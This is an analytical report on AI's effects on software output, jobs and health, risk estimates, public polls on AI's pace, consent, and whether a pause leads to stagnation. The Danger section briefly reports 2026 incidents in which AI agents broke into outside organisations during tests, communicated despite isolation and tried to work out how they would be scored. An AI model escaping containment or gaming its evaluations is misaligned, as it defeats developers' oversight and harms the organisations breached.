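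AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, developers saved 180 per cent more changes to their code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more software. The number of new apps generally rose in four large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

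Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two count equally at one stage of production, the output of that stage is

output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3)]^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same and code doubles, output rises by 21 per cent. If code becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26 per cent (both figures calculated here). Jones makes this "weak links" argument about the whole economy, and software provides some of the first direct support for it. The limit lasts only as long as people do the remaining steps. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was already reviewing 84 per cent of pull requests by the end of the study.

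Measured growth is consistent with ordinary growth plus a modest contribution from AI. It does not yet support the assumption of 10 per cent growth a year.

### Jobs

AI has not caused mass unemployment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

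Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

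The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. This resembles Japan's slowdown in the 1990s more than the mass layoffs in Pennsylvania. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But they admit that the gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. They call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

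Hiring is weak across the American economy. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although unemployment was only 4 per cent, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. Economists blamed a similar slowdown in 2025 on trade and immigration policy, and on firms investing in AI that were unsure how many people they would need. If this uncertainty is holding back hiring, young people can miss out on jobs because of AI before it can do the work.

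Workers are also getting a smaller share of what they produce. Pay and benefits made up 53.0 per cent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation, half as fast as output per hour. Pay also lagged behind output during Allen's pause in British wages, but workers' share was falling long before ChatGPT, and one year is far too short to show that the same thing is happening again.

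### Health

Jones's largest cutoffs assume that AI halves mortality. The age-adjusted death rate in the United States took 74 years to halve, from about 1,446 deaths per 100,000 people in 1950 to 722 in 2024, with the help of antibiotics, heart surgery, cancer drugs and a steep fall in smoking. American life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024, helped by a sharp fall in drug-overdose deaths. Nobody has identified an effect of AI in these national figures.

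AI has sped up the early stages of finding a drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule that acts on that target. The company says this took about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

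Other results are mixed. In December 2025, Takeda reported success in late-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of computer modelling and machine learning. Psoriasis rarely kills people, so the drug could improve many lives without reducing deaths much. In May 2025, Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped its treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

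In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the trials of molecules discovered with AI. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, only 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. AI seems better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at choosing the right biological target. If both rates held, the share of candidates that reach patients might roughly double, but ten second-phase trials are too few to rely on.

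Drug trials remain slow. An industry study of drugs tested between 2011 and 2020 found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first trial in people to approval. At that pace, a molecule that enters trials at the end of 2026 would be approved in 2037. AI may help to recruit patients and analyse results, but doctors still have to wait to see whether a treatment prevents deaths.

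Hospitals can adopt scan-reading AI much sooner. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers at screening than those working without it, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. In the two years after screening, doctors diagnosed 82 further cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not show whether fewer women died. AI can also weaken doctors' skills. In a Polish study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. After they had become used to AI, they found them in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

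Even if AI halved mortality, people would gain fewer years than Jones's model implies. He assumes the same chance of death at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy. But an adult's yearly chance of dying doubles about every eight years. If AI halved the death rate at every age, a 40-year-old woman would face the risks of a 32-year-old today and gain about eight years, not forty. Counting only years of life, she should then accept a one-time risk of death of up to about 17 per cent, instead of 50 per cent (calculated here). The much larger gains in Bostrom's models require medicine that stops ageing, and no trial has shown that any treatment can do this in people.

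### Danger

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from well below 1 per cent to near certainty. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 forecasters with excellent records and 80 experts to estimate various risks. The median forecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in late 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, and an average of about 14 per cent, for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power within 100 years.

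Small changes in wording can affect survey answers. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause any such catastrophe, and others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause one. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the median answer was 5 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second.

Discussion has not made the estimates converge either. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks studying each other's arguments. At the end, the median worried participant still put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent.

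Carlsmith tried a more systematic method in 2021. He broke a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, from the development of powerful AI systems to a permanent loss of human power, and guessed the probability of each step given the ones before:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the result is no more reliable than the six guesses. Lowering each guess by ten percentage points gives a product of 1.6 per cent, and raising each by ten, with the last one capped at 100 per cent, gives 12.7 per cent (calculated here). In Jones's model with a gamma of 2, the cutoff against ordinary growth is 4.9 per cent, so a change in the guesses too small for anyone to justify can reverse the decision.

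The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how well developers control their systems today. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, and that agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations, starting in April, during badly configured tests. Both developers then paused some of their work.

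In these incidents, two leading developers failed to contain their systems and were slow to notice. The incidents also cast doubt on Bostrom's plan to let test results decide when to launch, because the agents were trying to work out how they would be scored. However, the incidents did not come close to killing everyone, and we cannot infer from them how likely extinction is.

People are also checking less of what AI produces. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and many of those reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, so quality shows no sign of a sudden drop, but this measure could miss serious faults that appear later.

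The pattern is less clear among AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human review rates for AI-written and other changes typically differed by about 8 percentage points, but the difference disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted. The review rate dropped sharply only among contributors who appeared to run fleets of AI agents. In early 2024, other people already reviewed only about half of these contributors' work, and the share later fell below 30 per cent.

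None of this evidence measures how fast safety work reduces the risk, which is the most important input in Bostrom's timing model. The incidents may speed up safety work by revealing faults that developers can fix, as Barnett expects. But newer systems can do more damage when they fail, so the total risk could rise even as developers repair each known fault.

### How early data can mislead

Studies of AI often describe tools that people have already replaced. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI. Demirer and colleagues found that developers saved 40 per cent more code changes with early autocomplete tools, and 180 per cent more once they also used autonomous agents. They also found that gains grew the longer developers used AI, from about 1.5-fold after three months to twofold after nine, so a study that ended early would have missed much of the increase.

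Firms may also need years to reorganise around a new technology. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy, as Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* points out. Firms bear the costs of training staff and changing how they work before they see the benefits, and official productivity figures can meanwhile understate what they are building.

Other errors make AI look more powerful than it is. Early users tend to be those with the most to gain, and successful drug trials get more publicity than abandoned ones. An investment boom raises GDP even if the investments later fail. By late November 2026, investors were selling AI shares as doubts about funding grew, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Safety tests can exaggerate danger because evaluators ask models to attack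 computer systems, which few ordinary users do.

Official figures are also too noisy to reveal an acceleration in its first years. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubled every year, it would add 0.8 points after three years, less than the difference between productivity growth in 2024 and 2025. After a little over six years it would add 8 points, enough to lift growth from 2 to 10 per cent (calculated here). If the doubling stopped after three years, growth would never reach 3 per cent, even though it would have been the same on both paths up to that point.

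## What people say they would accept

The models assume that people want much longer lives and would accept some danger to get them. Surveys can test both assumptions, although most pollsters ask only whether AI is moving too fast.

### The public wants AI slower, not stopped

In February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow and 16 per cent were unsure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September, 64 per cent said too fast, 27 per cent said about right and 8 per cent said too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026; sample size from Interfax, *Большинство американцев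 выступают за замедление развития ИИ*).

The share answering "too fast" hardly moved between those two polls, although in that time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and several AI executives called for a slower pace. It had reached 71 per cent in one May poll by YouGov (2026). The larger change came earlier. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 only 49 per cent said AI development was too fast, while 30 per cent were content with the pace.

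Some polls offer no middle option between caution and speed. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed them down, and 23 per cent wanted speed despite errors. People who like the present pace have to pick a side in these polls, and few will pick the one that comes with errors.

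None of these questions offers stagnation as an answer, only "slower". A September 2026 CBS News poll did include the option of stopping AI completely, but very few people chose it and most wanted AI to slow down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The reasons for not stopping included medical breakthroughs and competition with China. Many people also like the AI they already have. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57 per cent called AI bad for society but 50 per cent called it good for themselves.

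The most detailed poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette showed 2,000 American adults a description of "superhuman AI" and then questioned them about it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent wanted it developed "as quickly as possible". Another 64 per cent wanted to hold it back. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of respondents wanted it never to be developed and 34 per cent wanted it developed only once it had been shown to be safe and controllable.

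The 30 per cent were rejecting one technology, not asking for stagnation. Most respondents to the same poll called faster economic growth (70 per cent) and cures for diseases (83 per cent) good reasons to build AI that only matches human experts. The answer chosen by 34 per cent is hard to interpret, because the question did not say what would count as safe or mention that people would die during the wait. People who would accept a 5 per cent risk and people who would accept none could both choose it.

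Some respondents also agreed with whatever the pollster put to them. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52 per cent of those who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but more of them supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

Bostrom argues that old and poor people have the most reason to hurry, but the polls do not show that they are in more of a hurry than others. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 worried more about the speed of AI than those over 60, which fits his argument. But in the Axios Harris poll, 91 per cent of baby boomers preferred slower progress, compared with 74 per cent of Generation Z. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, an immediate pause ranked second among the approaches supported by households earning under $50,000 a year, but was not in the top three for those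 earning over $100,000. None of these questions mentioned longer life, so people may have been thinking about their jobs instead.

### Researchers are evenly split

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. One question asked what rate of global progress over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), which removes the worry that rivals would race ahead. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate and 38 per cent a faster one.

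AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Of 1,580 researchers, 34 per cent preferred faster progress, 34 per cent slower progress and 29 per cent the current pace, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Support for "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent. Only one in ten invited researchers replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers also predate all the incidents of 2026.

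Over the same year, the researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. About half of them put it at 10 per cent or more, but 63 per cent of the sample wanted the current pace or a faster one. At least 14 per cent therefore gave an estimate that high and still did not want to slow down (calculated here, assuming that much the same people answered both questions). Some of them may think that going slower would not make AI safer, while others may be willing to take the risk.

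Newer surveys of researchers are too small to show whether their views changed in 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Even with a random sample, that figure could be off by nine points either way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI, but we cannot tell from the combined figure how many would stop it.

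### Whether people want much longer lives

Bostrom's largest cutoffs depend on people wanting to live for centuries. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 Americans whether they would take medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Only 38 per cent said yes and 56 per cent said no, though 68 per cent thought most other people would say yes. Respondents' median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

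These answers would considerably reduce the acceptable risk. A 40-year-old woman who expects to reach 80 and wants to reach 90 has ten years to gain, so under Bostrom's simplest model she should accept up to a 20 per cent risk of death, rather than 97 per cent (this report's calculation).

People answer differently when they are promised good health. Pew did not promise that the extra years would be healthy, and many respondents probably pictured four more decades of frailty. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans published in 2016, Yael Donner and colleagues asked how long people would want to live if they kept their physical and mental health, and about four in five chose 120 years or more. Answers can also vary with the country or the wording. In a Canadian survey that Nick Dragojlovic published in 2013, 59 per cent wanted to live to 120 if science made it possible.

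Bostrom assumes the health of a 20-year-old, so the question that guarantees good health is closer to his model. But a promise of health does not persuade everyone. In a 2021 study, the psychologists Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked roughly 900 American adults whether they would use a life-extension treatment. A third said yes, 42 per cent said no, and the rest were unsure. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 58 per cent called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build superhuman AI and 22 per cent called it a bad one. The figure for curing diseases was much higher, at 83 per cent, but that question concerned a weaker and less frightening kind of AI.

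Bostrom's averages are misleading when people want very different lifespans, just as they would be if access to the treatment were unequal. If 38 per cent of people want 1,400 years and everyone else wants only the 40 they already expect, the cutoff for the average life is still 93 per cent (calculated here). But the other 62 per cent, who would win a vote, have no reason to accept any risk for a longer life.

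### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a number that the polls leave out: the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he calls this his "Faust parameter" and says it might be as high as 2 per cent. This is a risk cutoff like Jones's, but the reward is knowledge instead of wealth or a longer life. With 8 billion people alive, a 2 per cent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, more than two and a half times the number who now die in a year.

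Aaronson's estimate of the danger is separate from the 2 per cent, though some readers confused the two. When pressed, he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent too. He thought it about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and before AI came along he had put the risk of catastrophe from causes such as nuclear war and climate change well above 2 per cent. He therefore favoured going ahead with "extreme caution". He was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time.

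To decide how fast AI should advance, a person needs both an estimate of the risk and a limit on the risk they would accept. Two researchers can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about the pace. One who shares Aaronson's Faust parameter and holds the median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey thinks the risk is five times as high as she would accept. Another with the same estimate who would accept a 20 per cent risk may want to go faster.

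None of the polls described so far measures ordinary people's Faust parameter. The Future of Life Institute's poll comes closest. In that poll, 58 per cent saw ending disease, ageing and death as a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66 per cent saw possible extinction as a good reason not to. At least 24 per cent must have accepted both reasons (calculated here), but pollsters did not ask them which was stronger. Health economists measure such trade-offs directly with a method called the standard gamble. They offer a patient a hypothetical treatment that either cures her or kills her, and vary the chance of death until she has no preference between the treatment and her present state. The same method would work for AI if pollsters made clear that the bad outcome would kill everyone else too.

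In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from peace to 80 per cent, so most people answered much as someone with a person-affecting view would. But when the researchers told people that the survivors would go on to have a very long and very good future, about three-quarters thought the last step was worse. People seem to care about future generations when somebody reminds them, so a pollster could probably raise or lower their Faust parameters by changing one sentence in the question.

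### Whose consent a launch would need

Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse Bostrom's gamble. If people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would typically find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent.

He has no survey to support this guess, and it is too low for purely personal risks. About 2 per cent of patients die during or soon after coronary bypass surgery, and people agree to it to gain a few more years of life. The guess is more plausible for a gamble that could also kill their children.

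A defender of Bostrom could answer that people are confused about what they want, and that on reflection they would choose the longer life expectancy. Haggstrom calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects trying to give people very long lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone. He argued in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that developers need informed consent. Requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, so he asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, an omission Haggstrom finds "shockingly elitist".

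Bostrom and Haggstrom are answering different questions. If 80 per cent of people refused a launch, Bostrom could still be right that it would lengthen the average life, and Haggstrom could still be right that nobody was entitled to go ahead. A good survey would show whether people had given permission, but not which future was better, because a majority can turn down something that would have helped them or agree to something that kills them.

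American polls suggest that developers would not get their majority today. In October 2025, a public statement whose signatories included five Nobel laureates called for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as Transformer reports. But Americans make up only about 4 per cent of humanity, so their polls do not predict a world vote. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 80 per cent of Indonesians said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. These figures do not predict a world vote either, because people who like AI products may still reject a risk of extinction.

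#### Unstable answers

People's answers to such questions may be too unstable to count as consent or refusal. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered the better chance of long-term survival, but 10 per cent of patients died during or soon after the operation. When the researchers gave the results as numbers of survivors, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent when they gave the same results as numbers of deaths. The wording swayed doctors as much as patients and students. Surgery was also more attractive when the researchers gave the figures as life expectancies, the form Bostrom uses to present the case for superintelligence.

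AI experts' answers also change with the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date by which every occupation could be automated was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Results also depend on who is asked. People who came to a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median probability of catastrophe between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

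This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for how much risk the public would accept, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of opinion, which has stayed the same through many changes of wording. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). In a more detailed version of the question, support for speeding up rose to 15 per cent, but support for slowing down stayed at 72 per cent.

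Better-informed people may also be more cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 79 per cent of those who knew most about current AI called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. Bostrom also cannot rely much on the objection, because he took his own gamma for lifespan from studies of similar trade-offs.

#### The people who die waiting

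Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Many of those who die each day might gladly have accepted the risks of rapid AI development, and status quo bias makes it easy to overlook that holding back is also a choice. If launching AI requires the consent of healthy people, then a ban would seem to require the consent of dying people whose last chance of a cure it removes.

Most legal systems treat allowing a death differently from causing one. A patient who cannot get an experimental drug dies of his disease, whereas the victims of a failed superintelligence launch would die because of something the developers did. The patient may also take great risks with his own life but not with his neighbours' lives, and nobody can launch a superintelligence for volunteers only. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that allowing a death is as bad as causing one. For her, a pause needs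 as much justification as a launch, and the polls are poor evidence that people have accepted the downsides of a pause, because none of the questions about speed mentions anyone who would die during the delay.

#### What a majority can agree to

Haggstrom's condition is closer to democratic approval than to informed consent, because in medicine each patient consents for herself. If two-thirds of the world voted to accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction, about 2.7 billion people would face it against their will or without a say. More than 2 billion people are children, who could not vote.

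Governments impose risks on people who voted against them, from road traffic to nuclear power stations, but those risks are small, and the victims or their families can often sue. Many constitutions also stop a majority from voting away anyone's right to life, however large the benefit to everyone else. Majority support therefore seems to be the minimum developers should need, as Haggstrom puts it, and people who believe in strong individual rights will say it is not enough.

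The voters would also need to know the risk. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation kills, but nobody could give voters a comparable figure for a launch.

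## Whether slowing down leads to stagnation

Someone who fears both an AI catastrophe and stagnation has an obvious third option: going more slowly. Anyone who says there are only two options has to argue either that no slower course is available or that slowing down tends to become permanent. A delay is very different from stagnation. Suppose AI would bring growth of 10 per cent a year, but people first spend two more years at 2 per cent. They would then reach each later level of income about 19 months late (calculated here), whereas under stagnation they would never reach it.

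### When harm cannot be undone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the main economic argument for a middle course. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. Their result follows from some harms being irreversible. It doesn't depend on the risk-aversion parameter gamma, because their planner is not risk-averse.

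In a simple example, using a new technology this year brings a gain of 10, and by the end of the year everyone will know whether it is harmful. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is, in which case anyone already using it will be stuck with a loss of 100. Waiting a year gives up the gain of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20, so it is better to wait. If people could always switch back, waiting would give up the gain without avoiding any loss.

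In the full model, each sector of the economy can switch to the new technology at any time. The technology is either harmless or will cause a disaster at an unknown date, for example through disinformation or cyberattacks. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even once it was clear that they harmed learning. A sector should switch when

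extra output now > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent and set λ at 5 per cent, so μ falls to 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows.

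The table shows the result when the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Acemoglu and Lensman put full adoption at about 40 years in one case and almost 60 in the other. The exact years are calculated here from their formula.

| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | year 18 | year 9 |
| Half have switched | year 35 | year 48 |
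| All have switched | year 43 | year 59 |
| All have switched, if firms decide | year 31 | year 40 |

The technology that brings faster growth should start spreading sooner but take longer to spread everywhere. It should take longer because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes the distant future count for more. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 71 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 3.8 per cent has a present value of 500 times. A few years' delay is a small loss by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

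Firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The last row of the table uses Acemoglu and Lensman's example, in which a firm counts only the square root of the damage to society. Risky sectors may also adopt before safer ones, since disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bar the others until a set date. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, instead proposes limiting research through a fixed tax on risky projects and a hard quota on experiments.

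The 40- and 60-year figures should not be taken as a timetable for AI, because they assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If the slower technology were already 20 per cent better at the start, the first sectors would switch in year 3 instead of year 18, and all would have switched by year 35 (calculated for this report). The formula also works only when growth stays below the discount rate, so it does not apply to the AI scenarios with 10 or 30 per cent growth.

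Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assumes that the technology improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it, and that people learn whether it is dangerous just by letting time pass. Both assumptions make waiting look less harmful. In reality, AI developers pay for research partly out of sales, and users discover many of the faults. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something or add to the danger, and they suggest studying trials in a few sectors. Their model supports using AI gradually while research continues, but it does not cover a pause in research or a laboratory disaster that happens before any sector has adopted the technology.

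### Fourteen ways a pause could backfire

Even if a slower course would be best, an attempt at one might produce something worse. Bostrom lists 14 ways this could happen.

A pause on AI development might not hold. Work could move to less careful developers, less cooperative countries or secret programmes run by governments that signed the agreement. An exemption for national security would push AI towards military uses, with less public oversight. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may also refuse to pause later, when it would help. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, later warnings lose credibility. The campaign itself could breed extremists, provoke AI companies into playing down the risks or convince governments that AI is worth racing for.

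A pause that held could also do damage. It might cause a recession and a zero-sum outlook, leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce, or require a system of control that drifts towards totalitarianism. Regulators might produce paperwork instead of safety. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the same money would buy 32 times as much after a ten-year pause. The ten-year pause that researchers proposed in October 2026 is designed to prevent this by changing which chips manufacturers make.

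The last danger on the list is that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever calling it permanent. The choice would then be between rapid change and stagnation after all.

Bostrom doesn't assign probabilities to these dangers, and he adds that calls for a pause could do some good even if they fail, for instance by attracting money for safety research. Several of the dangers also make each other less likely. For example, a pause that rivals easily evade will not halt technological progress. But the worst combination is still possible if open civilian research stops permanently while secret military research continues.

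His own timing model can be used to calculate how likely a pause would have to be to become permanent before it stopped being worthwhile. (All the limits given here are this report's calculations.) With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause raises the average person's expected years from 700 to 910, while a permanent ban would leave only 40. Pausing is therefore better than launching now if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below 24 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause is only eight months and gains so little that a 1-in-1,000 chance of its becoming permanent would cancel the benefit. At the current worldwide death rate, the limit is about 40 per cent for the higher starting risk, with a 19-year pause, and about 8 per cent for the lower, with an 11-year pause. The danger of a permanent ban is therefore a strong objection to pausing if the risk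 from AI is moderate, but a weak one if the risk is very high.

Some past moratoria have led to stagnation and others have not. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following February, most of the work resumed, and a biotechnology industry grew out of it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of their waste permanently. The government had not met that condition by 2025, and the ban was still in force. The biologists could answer their own question within months, while California's ban depended on someone else solving a problem that had no deadline.

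### Nuclear power and coal

Critics of a pause often use nuclear power as a warning. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* takes its name from an error Lewis Anslow described, the habit of assuming that stagnation is safer than acceleration. Society keeps changing even when a technology stops. Demand for electricity kept growing while reactors were delayed, and by this account the result was more coal, which opponents of nuclear power had not campaigned for.

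The data support part of this claim. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's decision to close more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In a 2022 paper, they found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. Edson Severnini found a similar switch in the Tennessee Valley, where the operator shut two large nuclear plants in 1985 and burned more coal.

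Germany's coal output roughly halved between 2010 and 2023, even though its nuclear output fell from about 140 terawatt-hours a year almost to zero. Renewable output more than doubled over the same period. The nuclear closures therefore only slowed the decline of coal. In the United States, coal power doubled between 1978 and 2000, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors, but nuclear output almost tripled as utilities finished the reactors they had already ordered. Utilities also canceled projects because costs rose and demand grew more slowly, so anti-nuclear protesters were not responsible for all of the extra coal.

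The comparison between nuclear power and AI holds only if slowing AI would lead people to use a more harmful substitute, as coal was for nuclear power. AI from a less careful developer in another country would be such a substitute, but older chatbots and human workers would not, since they are less dangerous than the models they would replace. The nuclear case is therefore a good reason to worry about a pause in one country, but a much weaker objection to a pause that every leading country observes.

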